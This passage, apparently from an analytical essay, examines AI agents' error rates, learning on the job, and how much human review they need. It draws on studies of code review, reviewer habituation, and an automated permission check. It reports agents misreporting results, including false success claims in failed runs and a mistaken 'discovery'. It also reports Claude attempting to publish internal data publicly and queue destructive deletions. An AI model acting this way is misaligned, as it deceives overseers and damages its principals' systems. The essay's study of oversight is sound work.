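| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation around 2040 | Too little evidence that AI research can keep accelerating itself |

The shorter forecasts depend less on agents' flat error rates at ordinary jobs than on whether AI research itself requires learning on the job. Patel argues that AI research is unusually suited to today's models, because laboratories mainly want to know whether a new method works, and they can often measure that. An agent that succeeds once in 11 tries is useful if a program can pick out the success overnight, even if the agent makes just as many errors next year. Patel has no such program for video editing and would have to watch all 11 versions.

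Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, objected that much of the difficulty of AI research is choosing measurements that models can't exploit. Patel replied that good ones exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. But Astra's trial experiment at Epoch AI illustrates Wu's concern. The agent misunderstood why its numbers were bad and reported a discovery. Running the experiment 11 times would not have helped unless someone noticed the faulty limit.

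METR's estimate doesn't settle this disagreement, since it covers only well-defined tasks. If the rest of AI research depends on judgement that people acquire over years in a laboratory, progress could slow once agents take over the parts a program can check. Agents' inability to learn on the job would then delay the research that Patel and Kokotajlo expect to give them that ability.

Learning may also arrive gradually, before research is fully automated. In 2025 Patel expected laboratories to release an early, flawed version of this ability well before a model that learned like a person. The recent gains from practice at Earthborne Rangers could be a sign of this. ByteDance's researchers estimate that learning speed on long tasks doubles every three months, though part of that gain probably reflects general ability. The assumption that agents never grow into a role is already out of date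 for some kinds of work, but there is still no evidence from an actual job that they do so as well as people.

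## What the error trend means for the amount of human oversight

A manager typically checks most of a new employee's work and then gradually checks less, partly because the employee makes fewer mistakes. The manager also learns which jobs the employee does well, and can expect them to do similar jobs about as well next month. Employees who are unsure usually ask, and most don't need the same correction many times.

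Reducing supervision of an agent is safe under similar conditions. A good record is useful evidence only while the model, harness, tools and kind of work stay the same, and a developer can replace the model overnight. Someone also has to be able to find the agent's remaining errors before they do much harm. The agent doesn't have to improve if its error rate is already acceptable. In that case, the employer only needs enough checks to establish that the rate is acceptable and to notice if it changes. The trend matters most when the error rate is still too high.

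### How much work reviewers must check

Suppose an agent gets 5% of tasks wrong, and its employer will accept errors in at most 1% of delivered work. Reviewers pick tasks at random, and find and fix every error in the tasks they check. They must then check

1 − (1% / 5%) = 80% of tasks.

If the error rate falls by 20% each time the agent's experience doubles, the required share falls too:

| Experience, compared with the start | Error rate | Share of tasks to check |
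|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 5.0% | 80% |
| 4 times | 3.2% | 69% |
| 16 times | 2.0% | 51% |
| 64 times | 1.3% | 24% |
| 148 times | 1.0% | 0% |

Reviewers reduce their checking slowly at first. After a sixteenfold increase in experience, the agent makes fewer than half as many errors, but reviewers still check half its work. A person who starts with one week's experience would need almost three years to reach 148 times as much. Many copies of an agent could do that much work in days, but they would benefit only if they shared what they learned and kept improving at this rate.

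If the error rate stays flat, reviewers have to check 80% of tasks indefinitely. New models could still make the checking unnecessary. If each release made a third fewer errors than the last, as in the earlier comparison with a new hire, four releases would bring the rate just below 1%. But the employer would need evidence about each new version, because the old version's record doesn't show how the new one behaves.

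Reviewers' workload also depends on how many tasks the agent does. If the number of tasks triples and the error rate stays at 5%, the number of checks triples too.

### Checking within a run

Reviewers can also check work partway through a run. In Zhao's model, a task of length *t* and typical difficulty has a total hazard, meaning its risk of failure added up from start to finish, of (*t*/*s*)^*k*, where *k* is the within-task shape. If a reviewer verifies the work after each of *m* equal pieces, and a fresh agent starts the next piece, the total becomes

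*m* · (*t*/(*ms*))^*k* = *m*^(1−*k*) · (*t*/*s*)^*k*.

Four pieces therefore cut the total hazard to a quarter if *k* is 2, leave it unchanged if *k* is 1, and raise it by about 74% if *k* is 0.6. For a task that an agent would otherwise complete half the time, the results are:

| | Success without redoing anything | Agent's work per finished task, if failures are redone | Checks per finished task |
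|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided task | 50% | 2.0 task lengths | 2.0 |
| Four pieces, *k* = 0.6 | 30% | 1.4 task lengths | 5.4 |
| Four pieces, *k* = 1 | 50% | 1.2 task lengths | 4.8 |
| Four pieces, *k* = 2 | 84% | 1.0 task lengths | 4.2 |

A chain of fresh agents does better than a single agent if *k* is above 1, as Zhao's reanalysis suggests it may be for leading models. One argument made online is that the chain always does worse, because each new agent goes back to the risky early part of the curve. This confuses *k* with Hamilton's *κ*, which is only a lower limit.

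The argument also assumes that one failed piece ruins the project. If reviewers can have that piece redone, dividing the task reduces the agent's work even when *k* is 0.6. At that value, the reviewers' load falls by about a third if checking time is proportional to the amount of work checked, but more than doubles if every check takes the same time.

The formula leaves out the drawbacks of handing work to a fresh agent, which has to read the project again and may not know why its predecessor rejected an obvious solution. These drawbacks may often be small, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did no worse on average in *EdgeBench* when the harness regularly gave their files and notes to a new session.

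Users seem to prefer a few well-placed checks. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 wanted to check in at key milestones and two only when something risky or unexpected happened. An agent's plan is one natural milestone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Some users may reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the difference doesn't prove that they check plans more carefully. Still, reviewing a plan lets users correct a mistaken assumption before the agent builds anything on it.

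### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened to reviewers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

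Output per developer roughly doubled, and the company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
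| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than similar ones by the same developers.

In the inspection example, reviewers with 3.1 times as many tasks and no more time could check only 26% of them instead of 80%. Staying within the 1% limit would then require the agent's error rate to fall from 5% to about 1.3%. If the error rate falls by 20% with each doubling of experience, that would take nearly 60 times the initial experience.

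The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, or the automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. But these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that is hard to maintain, which may take much longer to cause trouble.

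Other evidence suggests that automated review doesn't necessarily reduce people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. A survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found no sign that AI review eliminated the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. Its interviews suggest that developers adopt AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

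The decline in human review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed less as signs of automation increased. They left fewer comments per line of code, even on changes with no trace of AI.

### What one round of feedback achieves

People need to review less work over time if each correction prevents later mistakes. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a correction helps an agent complete the current job, which is a more limited benefit. They gave three models 322 simple jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Expert freelancers wrote a list of requirements for each job, marked which ones the agent had met and explained what was wrong. The agent could then try again.

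| Model | Jobs completed at first | After one round of feedback | Retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 51% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 32% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 34% | 19% |

These models are now old, and they had only basic tools. The agents also didn't get to retry without feedback, so some of the jobs they completed after feedback might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

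The feedback raised output without making review more efficient. Based on the published rates, experts had to assess about 2.9 submissions for each job that Claude Sonnet 4 completed, compared with 2.5 if they had stopped after the first attempt. The number stayed slightly above five for the other two models. A manager might accept a similar ratio from a trainee, expecting the corrections to improve the next job as well. Yi and colleagues didn't test whether a correction on one job helped with another. Unless the harness stores the feedback and the agent uses it, the employer has to pay experts to make the same corrections again.

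### How supervision changes with experience

People supervise agents differently as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

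Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with new users approving each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the increase in interruptions is automatic, because users who no longer see permission requests have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Interruptions don't seem to be increasing everywhere. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent at a stable rate of 3.5% to 5.2%. They objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts, so users who let an agent work alone for a while don't necessarily accept whatever it produces.

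Reviewers can also become less careful. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the share of reviews ending in approval rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects declined, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

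Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload best explains why some reviewers began to approve more, because those reviewers also commented less. But reviewers who find fewer faults will approve more and comment less too. The researchers did not measure the code's quality, and developers updated the agents during the study, so some of the added trust may have been justified.

An experiment by Anthropic avoids this problem because the right answer was known. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, and put a clearly dangerous command in one of the permission requests. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a much steeper fall than in most studies of the vigilance decrement. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its success rate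 didn't fall during a session.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than an employee would. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt the assumption that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share *d* of errors, they have to check 80%/*d* of tasks to meet the 1% limit in the inspection example. When *d* is below 80%, even checking every task isn't enough. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of errors would reduce a 5% error rate only to 4.3%.

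Adding a person to the automated check would have helped little. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. If two checks tend to miss the same things, they give less protection together than their separate success rates suggest.

### The agent or the person?

A team's results may improve over months of using an agent even if the agent learns nothing. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed experienced engineers at a German company that programs industrial robots. The engineers did realistic tasks with and without an agent on two days, eight weeks apart. They finished 14 of 21 tasks within the time limit without the agent and 4 of 21 with it.

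Some results with the agent improved. In automatic checks, 2 of 10 solutions followed all of the company's programming rules on the first day, and 5 of 8 did on the second. The model was the same, but the engineers had been able to practise with it, and the researchers had changed its setup so that it automatically received the programming manual and the task descriptions. Either change could have caused the improvement. The tasks also differed between the days, and without the agent, the number of solutions that followed all the rules fell from 6 of 10 to 1 of 7.

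The engineers' skill at using the agent seemed to matter more than their knowledge of robots. On the second day, only the engineer who used AI almost daily finished a task with the agent. The one who rarely or never used AI didn't finish any on either day. All of them gave the agent even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and their conversations became so long that the agent drifted away from correct solutions. With only four engineers on the first day and three on the second, the sample is too small for reliable comparisons between individuals.

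At He and colleagues' company, too, part of the gain grew as each person used AI more. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using it and was higher still among those who had used it more, though this may be partly because productive people use AI more. After three releases of new Claude models, developers who used AI gained no more than colleagues who didn't. This comparison is imprecise because few people still worked without AI, and it can't detect improvements that reached everyone at once.

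Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Counting only successes confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, users who appeared to be novices at the task succeeded in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Claude judged both expertise and outcome from the same transcript, so users who gave precise instructions and confirmed the results may have looked both more expert and more successful. But knowing the subject plausibly helps people notice errors and explain how to fix them.

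If the supervisor has done most of the learning, the employer loses that knowledge when the supervisor leaves, and a beginner can't safely supervise the agent as lightly. To find out, an employer could pair an experienced supervisor with a fresh copy of the agent, and a new supervisor with the copy that has months of notes.

### When a low average error rate misleads

In an average error rate, a misspelled heading and a deleted database each count as one error. Suppose an ordinary mistake occurs in 5% of tasks and costs $50, and a disaster occurs in one task in 10,000 and costs $1 million. Ordinary mistakes then cost an average of $2.50 per task, and disasters cost $100. Eliminating every ordinary mistake would cut the error rate from about 5% to 0.01% but would reduce the expected loss by only 2.4%.

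A good record also provides little reassurance about rare disasters. After about 300 tasks in a row without an error, an employer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that disasters happen in fewer than one task in 10,000, the employer would need about 30,000 tasks without one.

Anthropic describes several severe errors that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes on about 2,000 parts of a computing system and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An agent could do ordinary work well for months before a failed upload or similar obstacle led it to attempt something like this.

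Supervision can therefore depend on the possible damage as well as the error rate. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. If that is roughly right, requiring a person's approval for only those actions would take far less time than approving everything, and might also make people more attentive. But Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread. Even a reversible action may have caused other damage by the time anyone notices it. Anthropic also warns that its averages can hide unusually risky uses.

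Errors can also arrive all at once when many copies of an agent share a flaw. If 1,000 people each independently have a 1% chance of making a particular mistake on any day, about ten of them will make it daily, and rarely more than 20. A thousand copies of one model might have the same average error rate but go 99 days without the mistake, then all make it on the hundredth, when a form changes. Random checks before delivery are very good at catching a shared failure like this, and one correction may fix every copy. If a company had stopped checking because of the 99 good days, it would learn about the failure from its customers.

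Employees reduce the need for checking by pointing out work they are unsure about. An agent that did this well could need less checking even if it made just as many errors. If an agent had a 5% error rate and flagged a fifth of its tasks, which contained 80% of its errors, reviewers could meet the 1% limit by checking only that fifth. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But after the unannounced software changes in Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents reported success in nearly all of their failed runs, and Jiang and Colditz's agents checked their data less often as they went on. Reviewers who check only flagged work would miss such failures, so they also need to check some of the tasks the agent reports as finished.
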